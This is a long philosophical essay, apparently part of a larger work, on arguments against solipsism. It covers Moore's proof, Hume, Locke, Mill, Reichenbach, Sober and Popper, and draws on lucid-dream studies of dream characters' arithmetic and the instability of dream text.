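Garrett finds a better argument in Wittgenstein, with help from John Cook. People suppose that two people can never have the same headache, only similar ones. Cook compares this to saying that a man cannot have the same build as his father, only a similar one. If sensations are like builds, they are not private objects, and a private language has nothing to be about. But then Pole's conclusion does not apply to Ruth. Other people, if they existed, could understand her word "headache", so her language is not private, and she can use it to say that no other people exist. The argument would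 count against Thornton's stricter kind of solipsist, who can attach no meaning to a pain other than her own.

### Moore's two hands

G. E. Moore (not the Moore who wrote with Schwitzgebel) gave the best-known proof of an external world in a 1939 lecture. He held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external things exist. Other objects, such as shoes, socks or soap bubbles, would have worked as well. He called the proof perfectly rigorous because the conclusion followed from a premise he knew to be true. He said it was as absurd to suggest that he did not know the premise as to suggest that he did not know he was standing up and talking.

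Most philosophers have found the proof unsatisfying, and many think Moore tried to refute the skeptic and failed. Raff (2019), in *The Point of Moore's Proof*, argues that Moore wanted to produce a counterexample to Kant's claim that his own proof was the only possible one. On this reading, Moore was trying to prove that there are external things, not that anyone *knows* there are. A skeptic about knowledge could therefore say that Moore had not addressed her. Ruth cannot say this, because she holds that there are no hands and is wrong if Moore's premise is true.

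A solipsist will naturally deny Moore's premise, "here is a hand". Whether Moore begged the question depends on what someone needs before she can trust her eyes. In *G. E. Moore's Proof of an External World*, Chris Ranalli illustrates the problem with Susie, a visitor to an exhibition who looks at a wall that appears red. A companion asks whether it might be a white wall under hidden red lights. Susie answers that it looks red, so it is red, so there are no hidden lights. She has not ruled out the lights, because the wall's appearance supports "it is red" only if she already has some reason to think the lighting is normal. Wright believes Moore's proof fails in the same way, because the sight of a hand supports "here is a hand" only for someone who already has grounds for believing in an external world.

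James Pryor disagrees and thinks that if something looks to be so, a person is justified in believing it unless she has reason to doubt it. Otherwise she would need evidence against every skeptical hypothesis before she could trust her eyes, and it is hard to see where she could get it. Wright answers that people are entitled to believe in an external world without evidence. The argument from regularity might offer another answer because, if it works, it gives grounds for believing in an external world without assuming that the senses reveal one.

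Pryor also distinguishes between justifying a conclusion and persuading someone who doubts it. If Ruth believes in solipsism without evidence, she cannot reasonably accept that she has hands while she holds that belief, even though what she sees still gives her justification for accepting it. On this view, Moore's proof could not persuade Ruth, but it would establish that we have hands, which is more than most arguments against solipsism attempt to show. They argue only that experience has some unspecified source.

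### Refusing the demand for proof

Wittgenstein thought Moore was wrong to offer his hands as evidence. In *On Certainty*, he wrote that his having two hands was, in normal circumstances, as certain as anything he could produce in evidence for it, so he could not treat the sight of them as evidence. Someone who looked down and seemed to see no hands would suspect his eyes first.

On this approach, the existence of the world is part of the framework people use to investigate things, not something they discovered by investigating. When Ruth's friend checks whether the cat is in the kitchen, he takes for granted that there are kitchens. Asking him to prove that there is a world is like asking him to prove that logic is valid without using logic. If this is right, he does nothing wrong by ignoring Ruth's demand.

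But an assumption that people need in order to inquire might still be false. Stroud accepted that we could not give up some basic beliefs, or find them false, without ceasing to believe anything, and he allowed that even these might be untrue. It is also doubtful that every inquiry needs to assume that the external world exists. Schwitzgebel and Moore set out to conduct an inquiry without that assumption. If their procedure is coherent, one can treat the existence of the world as a finding.

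Hume granted that the skeptic's arguments have no answer, but thought that people are by nature unable to keep doubting. After a game of backgammon, the doubts fade. P. F. Strawson later combined this view with Wittgenstein's, and called skeptical doubts "idle" because they cannot change the beliefs we hold by nature. Ruth may well find solipsism convincing at her desk and forget about it when her cat wants to be fed.

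If Hume is right, philosophy will not stop anyone from believing that their friends exist. But his remark gives Ruth no reason to think that hers do. If she were the only mind in the universe and had the same experiences, she would find it just as hard to keep doubting.

### Settling for probability

Schwitzgebel and Moore call the responses of G. E. Moore, Hume and the later Wittgenstein "fallback maneuvers" and would prefer an argument that does not beg the question. They also think that Kant's attempted proof fails, and that Descartes's fails because it needs the doubtful premise that only a perfect being could cause the idea of one. They therefore follow Russell and ask whether solipsism explains experience as well as the existence of an external world does.

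Some philosophers suggest treating transcendental arguments in the same way, as inferences to the best explanation. The conclusion would be that the external world best explains something in experience, not that experience would be impossible without it. This makes the arguments less distinctive, but they no longer depend on the necessary connection between experience and the world that Stroud questioned.

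The objections to Kant also do less damage to an argument about probability. If Ruth heard a voice counting the seconds, she could date her experiences without an external world, so the mere possibility of such a voice defeats a proof that dating them requires one. An argument about probability can start from her actual experience, which includes no such voice. It also allows that a dreamt sun might cross the sky as regularly as a real one, since it concerns how likely her dreams would be to have that regularity.

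## The argument from involuntary and orderly experience

Ruth can add or remove stripes on a cat she imagines, but a grey cat she sees stays grey however hard she tries to think it striped. An obvious reply to solipsism starts from this difference. If nothing existed but her own mind, one might expect her to have more control over what she experiences.

### Seeing what one did not choose

The English philosopher John Locke made this argument in the seventeenth century. With his eyes shut, he could call up and dismiss the idea of the sun or the taste of sugar at will. But when he looked towards the sun at noon, he could not help seeing its light. He concluded that something outside him must cause the light, because otherwise he could have dismissed it as freely as a memory.

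Locke gave other reasons too. People who lack a sense organ never have the ideas that come through it, and nobody knows the taste of pineapple before trying one. Remembering a burn does not hurt as the burn did. The senses also confirm one another, so someone who sees a fire and suspects it is imaginary can resolve the doubt by putting a hand in it.

Ruth can accept all of this as facts about how her experiences are related. For example, a certain taste never comes before a certain kind of bite, and a certain sight goes with a certain feeling. Only the premise about control seems to concern anything outside her mind.

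Berkeley also relied on that premise, although he did not believe in matter. He observed that when he opened his eyes in daylight, he could not choose what he saw. Since these ideas did not depend on his own will, he inferred that another will produced them, and took it to be God's.

Locke and Berkeley both assume that whatever a mind does not will must come from outside it. In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume mentions experiences that make this doubtful. Pains and passions are just as involuntary as colors and sounds, and often more forceful, yet nobody thinks that a pain exists when no one feels it. People suppose that a fire's gentle warmth is in the fire, but they don't suppose the same of the pain they feel when they go too near it. In 1865 a reviewer in The Spectator argued similarly that a baby's hunger keeps coming back without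 any effort by the baby, so if that were enough to suggest an external object, hunger should seem as external as milk.

Locke could reply that a pain may have an external cause even though the pain itself is not external. A headache exists only while somebody feels it, but it may come from a blow to the skull. But Ruth, as a solipsist, does not believe that skulls exist outside her mind, and she can tell from the headache itself only that it began involuntarily.

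The narrator of Schwitzgebel and Moore's paper tests the premise by firmly willing the next card from what seems to be a deck to be the queen of clubs, but draws the ten of diamonds. Schwitzgebel and Moore do not count this against solipsism, because solipsism does not imply that people control their experiences. The result also fits solipsism and belief in an external world equally well, since someone drawing from a real, shuffled deck would fail 51 times out of 52 on average, and so would a solipsist whose card experiences came at random.

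Their other example is the shifting array of colors on a dark grey background that a person sees with closed eyes. Nobody can control these colors or predict them in detail, but a solipsist can regard them as patterns or random events in her visual experience, with nothing behind them. Schwitzgebel and Moore compare this to physics. Even if some material events are random and some physical laws have no further explanation, nobody has to believe in immaterial things behind the material ones.

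So the argument from control works only against someone who claims to produce her experiences at will. Nobody could will everything in her mind, because she would have to will each act of will before performing it, and so on without end.

Locke gave one more example, which suggests a better argument. While writing, he could decide which letters to form and so predict how the page would look a moment later. Once he had formed them, he could not choose to see them differently. What he saw was outside his control but, unlike the colors behind closed eyelids, it followed rules that he could learn. However, if he had seen a man a minute ago and was now alone, Locke thought it very probable that the man still existed but did not claim to know it.

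### Hume's fire, porter and letter

Hume asked why people believe that things go on existing when nobody perceives them. He noticed that the experiences we attribute to lasting objects have a special *constancy*. When he looked back after shutting his eyes or turning his head, he found the same mountains, houses and trees in the same order, and the same bed, table and books.

Some things do change while we are away, but in ways we recognize. When Hume returned to his room after an hour, his fire had burned down. He had watched other fires burn down about as much in about the same time, so the change did not surprise him. He called this second feature *coherence*.

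Passions are coherent too, in that one regularly leads to another. But Hume thought we never need to suppose that a passion existed unfelt to make sense of this pattern, whereas we do need to suppose that bodies existed unperceived to make sense of theirs. He gave two examples involving bodies.

Hume is sitting in his room facing the fire when he hears what sounds like a door turning on its hinges, and a little later a porter comes towards him. He has never known anything but a moving door to make that noise. If the door stopped existing when he turned his back on it, the noise contradicts all his past experience. The room is upstairs, and human bodies do not float, so the stairs the porter climbed must still exist too.

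Hume describes a porter handing him a letter from a friend who says he is two hundred leagues away. In Hume's experience, letters do not appear from nowhere. To account for this one, he has to suppose that a sea and a continent lie between him and his friend, and that posts and ferries carried the letter across them while he was thinking about something else.

Suppose Ruth has heard her front door creak a hundred times and was looking at it sixty of those times. The rule "when I hear the creak, I see a door move" holds in sixty of the hundred cases. The rule "when I hear the creak, a door is moving" may hold in all hundred, but only if the door continues to exist when she looks away. Her experience on its own has gaps, and she gets a rule without exceptions by filling them with things she did not perceive.

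### Why Hume thought this was only a habit

Hume did not accept this as an argument for an external world. He held that people learn what causes what by repeatedly finding two things together, which builds a habit of expecting one when they meet the other. Such a habit cannot be more regular than the experiences that produced it. Ruth has found the creak and the moving door together in sixty cases out of a hundred. When she concludes that a door moved in all hundred, she attributes to doors a regularity she has never experienced.

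Hume's explanation was that the imagination, once started on a train of thought, tends to continue, like a galley that keeps moving after the rowers have stopped. People who find some uniformity in things extend it until it is as complete as they can make it.

Hume thought this tendency too weak to support the belief in all external bodies on its own, so he also appealed to the constancy of our perceptions. When Ruth blinks, her view of her bookcase is so similar before and after that she takes the two views for a single thing. But the blink interrupted her view, which contradicts the idea that she saw a single, continuous thing. To avoid the contradiction, she imagines that the bookcase went on existing while her eyes were closed.

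Philosophers notice that perceptions cannot be lasting things. Pressing one eye with a finger makes everything look double, but nobody thinks a second set of objects has come into existence. So they say that perceptions come and go while objects persist behind them. Hume called this theory "the monstrous offspring of two principles", because it is meant to satisfy both reflection and imagination. He saw no evidence for it, since nobody has ever observed an object alongside a perception and found that one causes the other. He finally confessed that he was inclined to place no faith in his senses at all, and could not see how "such trivial qualities of the fancy" could ever lead to a rational system.

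This verdict depends on the rule that we may infer a cause only if we have observed causes of that kind together with their effects. The rule would also forbid Bacon's inference from heat to the motion of parts too small to see. If inference to the best explanation is legitimate, the porter may be evidence, and Hume came close to describing it that way. He wrote that the supposition of a lasting door gains "a force and evidence" because nothing else would reconcile his experiences.

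Ruth will reply that something else would. She can narrow her rule to say that the creak comes with the sight of a moving door whenever she is facing the door. The new rule does not explain why she ever hears the creak with her back turned, but the other forty cases no longer contradict it.

### Russell's hungry cat

The fire is harder for Ruth to explain than the door, because it changed while Hume was out of the room. Russell gave a similar example in *The Problems of Philosophy*. A cat that exists between meals can get hungry in the ordinary way, but Russell found it "odd that appetite should grow during non-existence as fast as during existence" if the cat stops existing whenever he is not looking at it. He added that a cat made only of patches of color could not be hungry, any more than a triangle could play football. He also found it very hard to believe that no thought lies behind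 the words when people seem to speak.

The remark about the triangle does not trouble Ruth. She agrees that the patches are not hungry, and she thinks nothing else is either, apart from herself. She therefore has to explain only why she hears loud meowing some hours after she last saw a full bowl, and not a cat's hunger.

The solipsist can reply that her own hunger works the same way. She eats at noon, gets absorbed in a book, and is hungry at six. She feels no hunger in between, and according to Hume, nobody supposes that feelings exist unfelt. If a law can connect a meal directly with hunger six hours later, another law can connect the sight of a full bowl with meowing six hours later. Russell could answer that her stomach was emptying all afternoon, which is the sort of unobserved process she denies. If he is right, her own hunger supports his argument as much as the cat's does.

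Russell expected the objection that cats also seem hungry and people also seem to speak in dreams. He replied that our dreams are more or less suggested by waking life, and that science can more or less explain them if there is a physical world.

Schwitzgebel and Moore find both the examples and this reply inadequate. A solipsist can say something very similar about waking life. If she assumes that only her mind exists, she can explain the cat and the people as imperfect projections of herself, based on what she knows about herself by introspection. Schwitzgebel and Moore admit that this explanation is sketchy, but point out that the scientific explanation of dreams is too. They also doubt Russell's claim that realism is the simpler hypothesis.

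Their criticism is fair to the one sentence Russell wrote, but it does not show that "projection" explains much. Ruth still has to say which experiences follow which, and why the bowl matters to the meowing.

### Mill's possibilities of sensation

The most developed answer available to her comes from John Stuart Mill (1865), in *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*. Mill sees a piece of white paper on a table and goes into another room. He no longer has any sensations of the paper, but he is sure that he would have them again if he went back, and that this has been true ever since he left. He thought this is all anyone means by saying the paper is still there. He defined matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation", where a possibility is something a person would experience under certain conditions.

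These possibilities come in groups. When Mill sees the paper, he knows he could also touch it or see it from the other side. The possibilities also extend to places he has never been. He believes that Calcutta exists and would still exist if all its inhabitants left or died. When he examines this belief, he finds only the thought that if he were suddenly on the banks of the Hooghly, he would have the sensations that lead him to say Calcutta is there.

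Mill thought his definition kept everything that matters in practice. Defenders of matter often pointed out that skeptics step aside to avoid walking into a post. Mill replied that this proves only that skeptics believe in permanent possibilities of sensation, in this case a painful one.

Mill was not a solipsist, but Ruth can borrow his theory to deal with Hume's examples. To say there is a door behind her is to say she would see one if she had the experience of turning round. To say the fire burned down while she was out is to say she would have seen flames if she had come back early, and embers if she had come back late. This fills the gaps in her experience, seemingly without mentioning anything outside her mind.

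Schwitzgebel and Moore take laws of this sort seriously. When someone sees a round thing and reaches for it, she usually also feels something round. A real sphere would explain both experiences, but they think a whole new kind of thing is a lot to assume to explain one pattern. The visual and tactile experiences might be related directly to each other. Ruth also might not have noticed all such laws. For example, the afterimage of a bright light might always have the complementary color without her realizing it.

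Mill's theory is hard to use this way because he admitted that fixed sequences seldom hold between actual sensations. He wrote that they mostly hold between groups of possibilities of sensation, which change whether or not anybody is having the sensations. For example, the fire goes out while we sleep, and the corn ripens while we are away.

On Mill's theory, the journey of Hume's letter consists almost entirely of sensations that Ruth would have had if she had been standing in the right places: the sight of a mailbag, then of a ferry, then of a porter on the stairs. If nothing exists but her mind, a series of sensations that she never had led to her seeing the letter. A realist can say that she would have seen a mailbag because there was one, while Ruth has to accept that she would have seen it without any explanation of why.

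She might explain the fire more easily, because she saw it before she left. Perhaps the sight of the flames, together with a law, determined what she would see at each later moment. But she had no such experience of the letter before it arrived. She could accept without explanation that letters sometimes appear. Realists also leave their most basic laws unexplained, but they can usually explain why a letter arrived.

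### Whether the laws can leave out objects

Mill's conditions also refer to bodies, the things he was trying to define. He would see the paper again *if he went back into the room*, and he would have the sensations of Calcutta *if he were on the banks of the Hooghly*. Ruth has to describe the room and the river bank as possible sensations too, or she will be assuming an external world in her laws.

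She could replace "if I went back into the room" with "if I had experiences like those of walking down the corridor and opening the door". But she might have these experiences and still see no paper, because the light was off, a draught had blown the paper under the table, or she was dreaming. She would have to add each of these exceptions to the law. The draught is a physical event, so she must then describe it in terms of further possible sensations, and that description will have exceptions of its own. Even for a single sheet of paper, the list of exceptions seems to have no end.

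Mill also argued that the possibilities seem more real to us than our sensations do because other people share them. Someone else in the room would see the paper too, though they would not have Mill's sensations of it. He concluded that the world of possible sensations exists outside him. Ruth can't use this part of the theory, just as she couldn't rely on the testimony of Russell's dinner guests.

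The laws Ruth needs may still exist, since a law can hold even if nobody can write it down. Schwitzgebel and Moore say that they could not fully express the pattern that connects seeing round things with feeling them, but they still regard it as fairly straightforward. However, if Ruth cannot state her laws without mentioning objects, she cannot use them to make predictions of her own, and nobody can check whether they fit her experience.

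### Shadows on two walls

We can say that a melody continues during the rests between its notes, or that it stops and starts again, without disagreeing about any fact. Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Impressions and the External World*, discusses whether the paper in the next room is related to our experiences as a melody is to its notes. If it is, then whether the paper exists unseen depends only on how we define our words. The positivists, who thought much as Carnap did, accepted this. Reichenbach did not, and he imagined a world to explain why.

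In this world, all of humanity lives inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. Light passes through the cloth, but nobody can see through it. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A friendly ghost has set up mirrors that cast a second shadow of each bird on one of the side walls. The ghost has also arranged forces that keep people away from the walls, so they can study the shadows only from a distance.

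At first the people in the cube take the shadows for dark spots that wander at random. Then someone looks through a telescope and notices that the spots come in pairs. If a shadow on the ceiling has a short neck, there is usually one on the wall with a short neck as well. The two follow different paths, but when one wags its tail or loses it in a fight, the other does the same at the same moment. The discoverer, whom Reichenbach calls a Copernicus, concludes that each pair comes from a single animal outside the cube.

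The positivists in the cube reply that talk about birds is only another way of talking about pairs of shadows. Reichenbach answers that the two theories are not equally probable given the facts. Suppose that a shadow wags its tail during one second in every hundred. If the shadows were independent, the chance of ten given wags on the ceiling all coinciding with wags on the wall would be (1/100)¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If one bird cast both shadows, the coincidences would be almost certain.

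In 2011, Elliott Sober found two lines of reasoning in the argument. The one just given relies on the law of likelihood, the principle that evidence favors whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. This reasoning is enough to show that the shadows do not match by chance.

But the positivists can change their theory. They can say that a law of nature connects the shadows directly, so that whatever happens to one also happens to its partner. This theory predicts the same observations inside the cube as the theory about birds. The evidence *E* is then equally probable on both, and the first fraction on the right of this equation is 1:

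P(birds | *E*) / P(direct law | *E*) = [P(*E* | birds) / P(*E* | direct law)] × [P(birds) / P(direct law)]

However often the tails wag together, the comparison depends on how probable each theory was to begin with. The other line of reasoning that Sober found concerns these initial probabilities. Reichenbach's physicist thinks the bird theory is more probable because, whenever people inside the cube have seen two shadows change together in this way, a third thing was casting them. So there is probably a third thing in this case too.

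Unlike the people in the cube, who have seen shadows together with the things that cast them, Ruth has never seen an experience together with an external object. As Schwitzgebel has pointed out, that makes it hard to apply the physicist's reason to her case, and the reason is not true in general. If a mirror reflects light from one screen onto another, a spot on the first can cause a spot on the second.

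Reichenbach showed that Ruth's inability to get outside her own experience is less special than it seems. Even if someone cut a hole in the ceiling and saw a bird, the theory would only become more probable, not certain, because the "bird" might be an image formed by light from the two shadows.

### Waves at the beach

Sober tried to do without the physicist's reason. He imagines sitting on a beach, where he sees waves break and hears them crash. The sights and sounds match, so something must connect them. He can test whether one causes the other by stopping each in turn. When he shuts his eyes, he still hears the crashing, and when he blocks his ears, he still sees the waves. So neither causes the other, and they probably have a common cause.

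The common cause might itself be an experience. Sober considers whether his intention to go to the beach caused both the sights and the sounds. This would explain why he has beach experiences at all, but not why each crash comes just as he sees a wave break. Even if his intention stays the same all afternoon, he is far more likely to hear a crash when he sees a wave break. He challenges the solipsist to find an experience that explains this pattern better.

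One way to refuse the challenge is to deny that every such correlation needs a common cause. The physicist David Mermin described a device, based on quantum mechanics, with two detectors far apart. Each has a switch with three settings and flashes red or green when a particle reaches it. Whenever the settings match, the colors do too, as if the two particles had left their source with the same instructions. But any such instructions would make the colors agree in at least five of the nine combinations of settings. When the settings vary at random, the colors agree only half the time, so shared instructions can't explain the correlation. The surf doesn't require this kind of physics, and a common cause is still the natural explanation there. But Sober's principle has exceptions, and Ruth could claim that her experience is another one.

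Schwitzgebel thinks a solipsist can meet the challenge directly. The common cause could be her first beach-like experience, which produces all the later ones, or each experience could produce the next. If Ruth's eyes seem to be shut, the sound she hears now causes both the sound she hears next and what she will see if she seems to open them. If she has also blocked her ears, her belief that she will soon have beach-like experiences again causes the later ones.

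This may be enough for short interruptions, but longer ones bring back the problem of Hume's fire. Suppose Ruth falls into a dreamless sleep in her deckchair and wakes an hour later to find the sea at her feet. She had no experiences during that hour, so the chain has a gap, and her last thought before it may have been about lunch. A wide solipsist can say that an unconscious part of her mind kept track of the tide. A narrow solipsist has to say that what she saw before she fell asleep acted directly on what she saw an hour later. The narrow solipsist also needs similar laws for the fire, the cat and everything else that seems to change while she isn't experiencing it. A realist can explain all these cases by saying that the things went on existing and changing in the meantime.

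## The argument that the world exceeds what one mind could produce

Ruth owns a recording of Bach's Mass in B minor, but she has never managed to compose a decent hymn tune. In *The Metaphysical Problem*, Popper argues that a gap like this, between what a person can experience and what they can create, is reason enough to reject solipsism. He had often tried to copy Bach, and the attempts made him appreciate Bach's inventiveness more.

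1. I could not have composed Bach's music or written the *Iliad*.
2. If solipsism were true, I would have done both, because nothing would exist except my mind and what it imagines.
3. So solipsism is false.

Popper's other examples include Mozart, Rembrandt and *The Tempest*. He joked that he was even less able to draw an average comic strip, invent a television advertisement, or write some of the books on induction that he had to read. These humbler examples show that his argument doesn't need works of genius, only things that he could not have made.

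He then extended the argument to nature. He could not have imagined anything as beautiful as the mountains and glaciers of Switzerland, or even some of the flowers and trees in his own garden. "I know that ours is a world I never made," he wrote.

Popper admitted that the argument is inconclusive, because he might be underrating himself in his dream while also overrating himself. He did not explain how, but perhaps a dreamer can underrate her powers of invention and overrate what she has invented. He also allowed that "the category of creation may not be applicable". The argument still satisfied him completely, perhaps, he said, because he had never really doubted that other minds and bodies exist. He came to see solipsism as a form of megalomania. This criticizes solipsists more than their view, since someone could believe that only her mind exists without thinking highly of it.

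### Descartes's idea of God

Popper noticed that his argument resembles one of Descartes's. In the third of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes searches his mind for an idea that he could not have caused himself. If he finds one, it will follow that "I am not alone in the world", but otherwise he will have no good reason to believe in anything besides himself.

The search depends on the principle that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Descartes thought that reality comes in degrees. A substance, such as a stone, has more of it than a quality, such as the stone's shape, and an infinite substance has more than a finite one. He also applied the principle to ideas, so the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents.

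Descartes thought he could have produced most of his ideas himself. He could have put together the ideas of other people, animals and angels from his ideas of himself, of bodies and of God. He found nothing in his ideas of bodies so excellent that he could not have originated it. He could get the idea of duration, for example, by noticing that he exists now and remembering that he existed before. The exception was the idea of God, which represents an infinite, all-knowing and all-powerful being. He concluded that a finite mind could not be the source of that idea.

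One might object that a finite mind can form the idea of the infinite by thinking away its own limits, as we think of darkness by removing light. Descartes replied that he could not know that he doubted or lacked anything unless he already had the idea of a more perfect being to compare himself with. This is hard to believe, since a person can notice that she doesn't know where the cat is without comparing herself to someone who knows everything.

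Popper's version drops God, the degrees of reality and the claim to certainty. He needs only to compare his own talents with what he sees and hears. He also disagrees with Descartes about whether he could have originated the ideas of ordinary things. Descartes thought he could have originated the idea of a body because he was considering general features such as size, shape and motion, and anyone who can think of shapes can put together the idea of a mountain. Popper had particular mountains in mind, and a person may understand shapes without being able to invent the Matterhorn.

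Descartes came closer to Popper in his reply to the Dutch theologian Caterus, included in Jonathan Bennett's version of the *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* (2017). He imagined someone with the idea of a highly intricate machine. That person might have seen such a machine, might know a great deal about mechanics, or might be clever enough to invent it without previous knowledge. With a Bach fugue in place of the machine, Popper's argument is that he has neither the skill nor the genius to invent it, so he must have heard music that somebody else wrote.

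Descartes also held that all the intricacy in the idea must exist in its cause, either in the same form or in a higher one. Popper does not need this principle. Frost is a counterexample to it, because frost forms intricate patterns on a window from water vapor that has no such pattern.

### Three meanings of "could not"

Whether Popper's argument works depends on what "could not" means. When Ruth says that her mind could not have produced the Mass in B minor, she might mean any of these:

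- She could not have composed it *on purpose*, however hard she tried.
- No *process* in her mind could have composed it, including processes that she neither controls nor notices.
- She could not have had the experience of hearing it *at all* if only her mind existed, even if nobody composed the music and the sounds simply occurred.

Popper's failed imitations of Bach are good evidence that he could not have composed the music deliberately. But solipsism does not imply that he composed it deliberately, any more than it implies that Ruth chooses her headaches. On this reading, Popper's first premise is true but his second is false.

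Descartes made a similar point about the heat of his fire, which he felt whether he wanted to or not. But he added that he might have some power he did not fully know, which produced ideas without any help from external objects, as he had always thought happened in dreams. Popper might have had such a power too, even though he could not write like Bach when he tried.

Suppose instead that Popper means no process in his mind could have composed the music. A wide solipsist might accept his second premise on this reading and say that an unconscious part of her mind wrote the Mass. Popper would then have to show that the unconscious part is no more talented than the conscious one. His attempts to copy Bach are some evidence of this. If Ruth's mind contained a composer as good as Bach, it would be odd if she could use none of that skill when she tries to write a hymn tune. But many mental skills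 are hard to use at will; for example, people who speak their native language perfectly often can't state its grammar.

A narrow solipsist rejects the second premise even on this reading. She believes that she hears the Mass, but not that any process composed it. To refute her, Popper would need to claim that nobody could have such an experience in a world with only one mind. Facts about his talents do not support that claim, and it is probably false. If someone picked notes at random from the twelve in the chromatic scale, the chance that the first twenty would match a given theme is tiny but not zero: (1/12)²⁰, or about one in four thousand billion billion.

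As a strict proof, the argument needs a premise that nobody has established. Replacing "could not" with "probably would not" makes it more convincing. It then depends on how surprising it would be for Ruth to hear such music if only her mind existed.

### Whether experiences need a maker

Ruth's best reply is that experiences don't need a maker, so she can say that neither she nor anyone else composed the Mass. Popper assumed that if the music existed only in his mind, his imagination would have created it. Ruth can deny this, just as she can deny designing the colors she sees with her eyes closed. Popper seems to have had this reply in mind when he said that the category of creation might not apply.

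Caterus made a similar objection to Descartes. He said that being thought of is like being seen, because it tells us something about the thinker but nothing about the thing. A mind can think of something that does not exist, and what does not exist cannot have a cause. So although Caterus had the idea of God, he saw no need for a cause of what the idea represented.

Descartes agreed that a machine which exists only in someone's thoughts doesn't need a cause outside them, but he still wanted to know why the person was thinking of such an intricate machine. Saying that the person's intellect produced the thought doesn't answer this, because the intellect produces thoughts of crude machines too. Ruth can accept that the question makes sense and say that the intricacy has no further explanation, since realists also have to stop explaining somewhere.

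Mountains seem to support Ruth's position, because realists don't believe that anyone designed the Alps. If Popper's inability to invent a glacier showed that someone more talented had invented it, the argument would lead to God, as Descartes's did, rather than to a physical world. A realist could instead argue that a mountainside contains far more detail than Ruth can imagine at once. But she has to account only for the detail she has experienced.

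However, a thing that nobody designed can still have a history. Snow fell in the Alps, turned to ice under its own weight and ground out the valleys, which is why many of them are U-shaped. The Mass also has a history, because Bach reworked parts of it from his earlier cantatas. If Ruth listens to one of those cantatas after the Mass, she may recognize the music. A realist can explain the resemblance and why hundreds of other pieces follow the same habits of harmony and counterpoint.

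If Ruth says that the music simply occurs, she leaves these resemblances unexplained. If she proposes a law to cover them, she has the same trouble she had with the cat. To predict what an unfamiliar cantata will sound like, she has to rely on what scholars know about how Bach composed.

### Arithmetic in dreams

Dreams offer some evidence about what a mind can produce without being aware of producing it. On the ordinary view, a sleeping brain creates the people and places in a dream with little help from the senses. Psychologists have studied this with lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming and can try to carry out a plan they made while awake.

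Tholey (1989), in *Consciousness and Abilities of Dream Characters Observed During Lucid Dreaming*, asked nine experienced male lucid dreamers to set tasks for the people they met in their dreams, and collected reports of 92 lucid dreams. Some characters could draw, write and find rhymes. Tholey accepted that dream characters could perform a task if at least three dreamers reported a success, so his results show what such characters can sometimes do, but not how often.

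The dream characters were poor at arithmetic. In an earlier series of 32 dreams, none of 60 characters solved a problem with an answer above 20. A few later managed five times five or six times six, but in each case the dreamer knew the answer first. One boy said that three times four was eleven. When the dreamer laughed, the boy explained that he had been adding seven and four.

In *Lucid Dream Mathematics*, Stumbrys, Erlacher and Schmidt (2011) tested dream characters' arithmetic more closely, using twelve lucid dreamers recruited through a German website. Participants whose surnames began with A to L asked dream characters to add and subtract, starting with 3 + 4 and 18 − 6. The others asked them to multiply and divide, starting with 4 × 2 and 15 ÷ 3. If a character's answers made sense, the dreamer could try harder problems.

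The participants sent in 18 reports, which contained 47 usable attempts:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Correct | 13 |
| Partly correct | 5 |
| Incorrect | 20 |
| No valid answer | 9 |

Two characters ran away when they heard the question, and one of them started to cry. Another declined to work out 18 − 6, as if the dreamer had asked about something private. The characters did better at multiplication and division than at addition and subtraction, possibly because the dreamers had memorized their multiplication tables.

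The study was small, participants carried it out at home, and only 10 of the 18 reports followed the instructions about which problems to start with. Sleep may also have contributed to the errors, since some participants made mistakes themselves. One felt throughout the dream that 8 was as much as 10. But dreamers can sometimes do arithmetic correctly. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* describes a man who was dreaming about a video game when experimenters twice played him the words "8 minus 6". Both times, he signaled the right answer with his eyes.

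These results give Popper some support. Some of the people Ruth meets while awake are much better than she is at arithmetic, while the people in these dreams were mostly worse at it than a schoolchild. In one dream, however, a man asked his brother to divide 15 by 3, and the brother said 5 while the dreamer was thinking that the answer was 3. If the dreamer's brain produced the brother, something in it got the answer right when the dreamer got it wrong. So even if Ruth cannot consciously solve a problem, another process in her mind might.

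### Text in dreams

Ruth's copy of the *Iliad* has more than fifteen thousand lines, and whenever she turns back to a page, the words are the same. Text in dreams is much less stable. In 1985 Stephen LaBerge, who studies lucid dreaming, reported that in his own lucid dreams, writing had never stayed the same when he looked away and read it again.

LaBerge, Steiner and Giguère (1996), in *To Sleep Perchance to Read*, tested this with 46 lucid dreamers. Each looked for writing in a dream, ideally one to four words long, and read it aloud. The dreamer then looked away, repeated the words twice, and looked back intending to see the same thing. The writing had changed for 38 of the 46, or 83 percent. Of the other eight, seven looked a second time, now expecting a change, and six saw one. One dreamer watched "Security Driving Service" turn into "Parrot 223". In another dream, a stop sign switched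 from English to Spanish.

LaBerge and colleagues explain that when we read a book while awake, we have to construct an understanding of it, but in a dream we have to construct the book as well. They cannot say how much the dreamers' intentions mattered, because everyone tried to keep the text the same before trying to change it. Some participants had presumably also heard that dream text changes, and so may have expected it to. Even so, most participants saw the text change when they were trying to keep it the same.

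If Ruth's mind produces her waking experience, it keeps a long poem fixed for years, including the lines she has forgotten. Most of the dreamers in this study could not keep a few words fixed while they looked at their hand. This suggests that waking life is not produced in the same way as a dream, though it doesn't rule out a mind that could keep the poem fixed.

### Solutions and music that came in dreams

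Popper's case would be weaker if dreamers sometimes produced things they could not have produced while awake. *An exploratory study of creative problem solving in lucid dreams* (Stumbrys and Daniels, 2010) mentions several famous stories of this kind. Friedrich August Kekulé is said to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, and Otto Loewi the idea for an experiment on a frog's heart that won him a Nobel Prize. Robert Louis Stevenson said a dream inspired *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*. But Kekulé was already a chemist and Stevenson already a novelist. Their dreams would be stronger evidence against Popper if they had produced ideas outside the dreamers' own fields.

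Ordinary people also report useful dreams. Stumbrys and Daniels describe a 1993 study in which Deirdre Barrett asked 76 college students to choose a personal problem and try to dream about it every night for a week. About half had a dream related to the problem, and the students thought that 70 percent of these dreams contained a solution. Independent judges found a possible solution in half of them. But the students probably knew more about their own problems than anyone else did.

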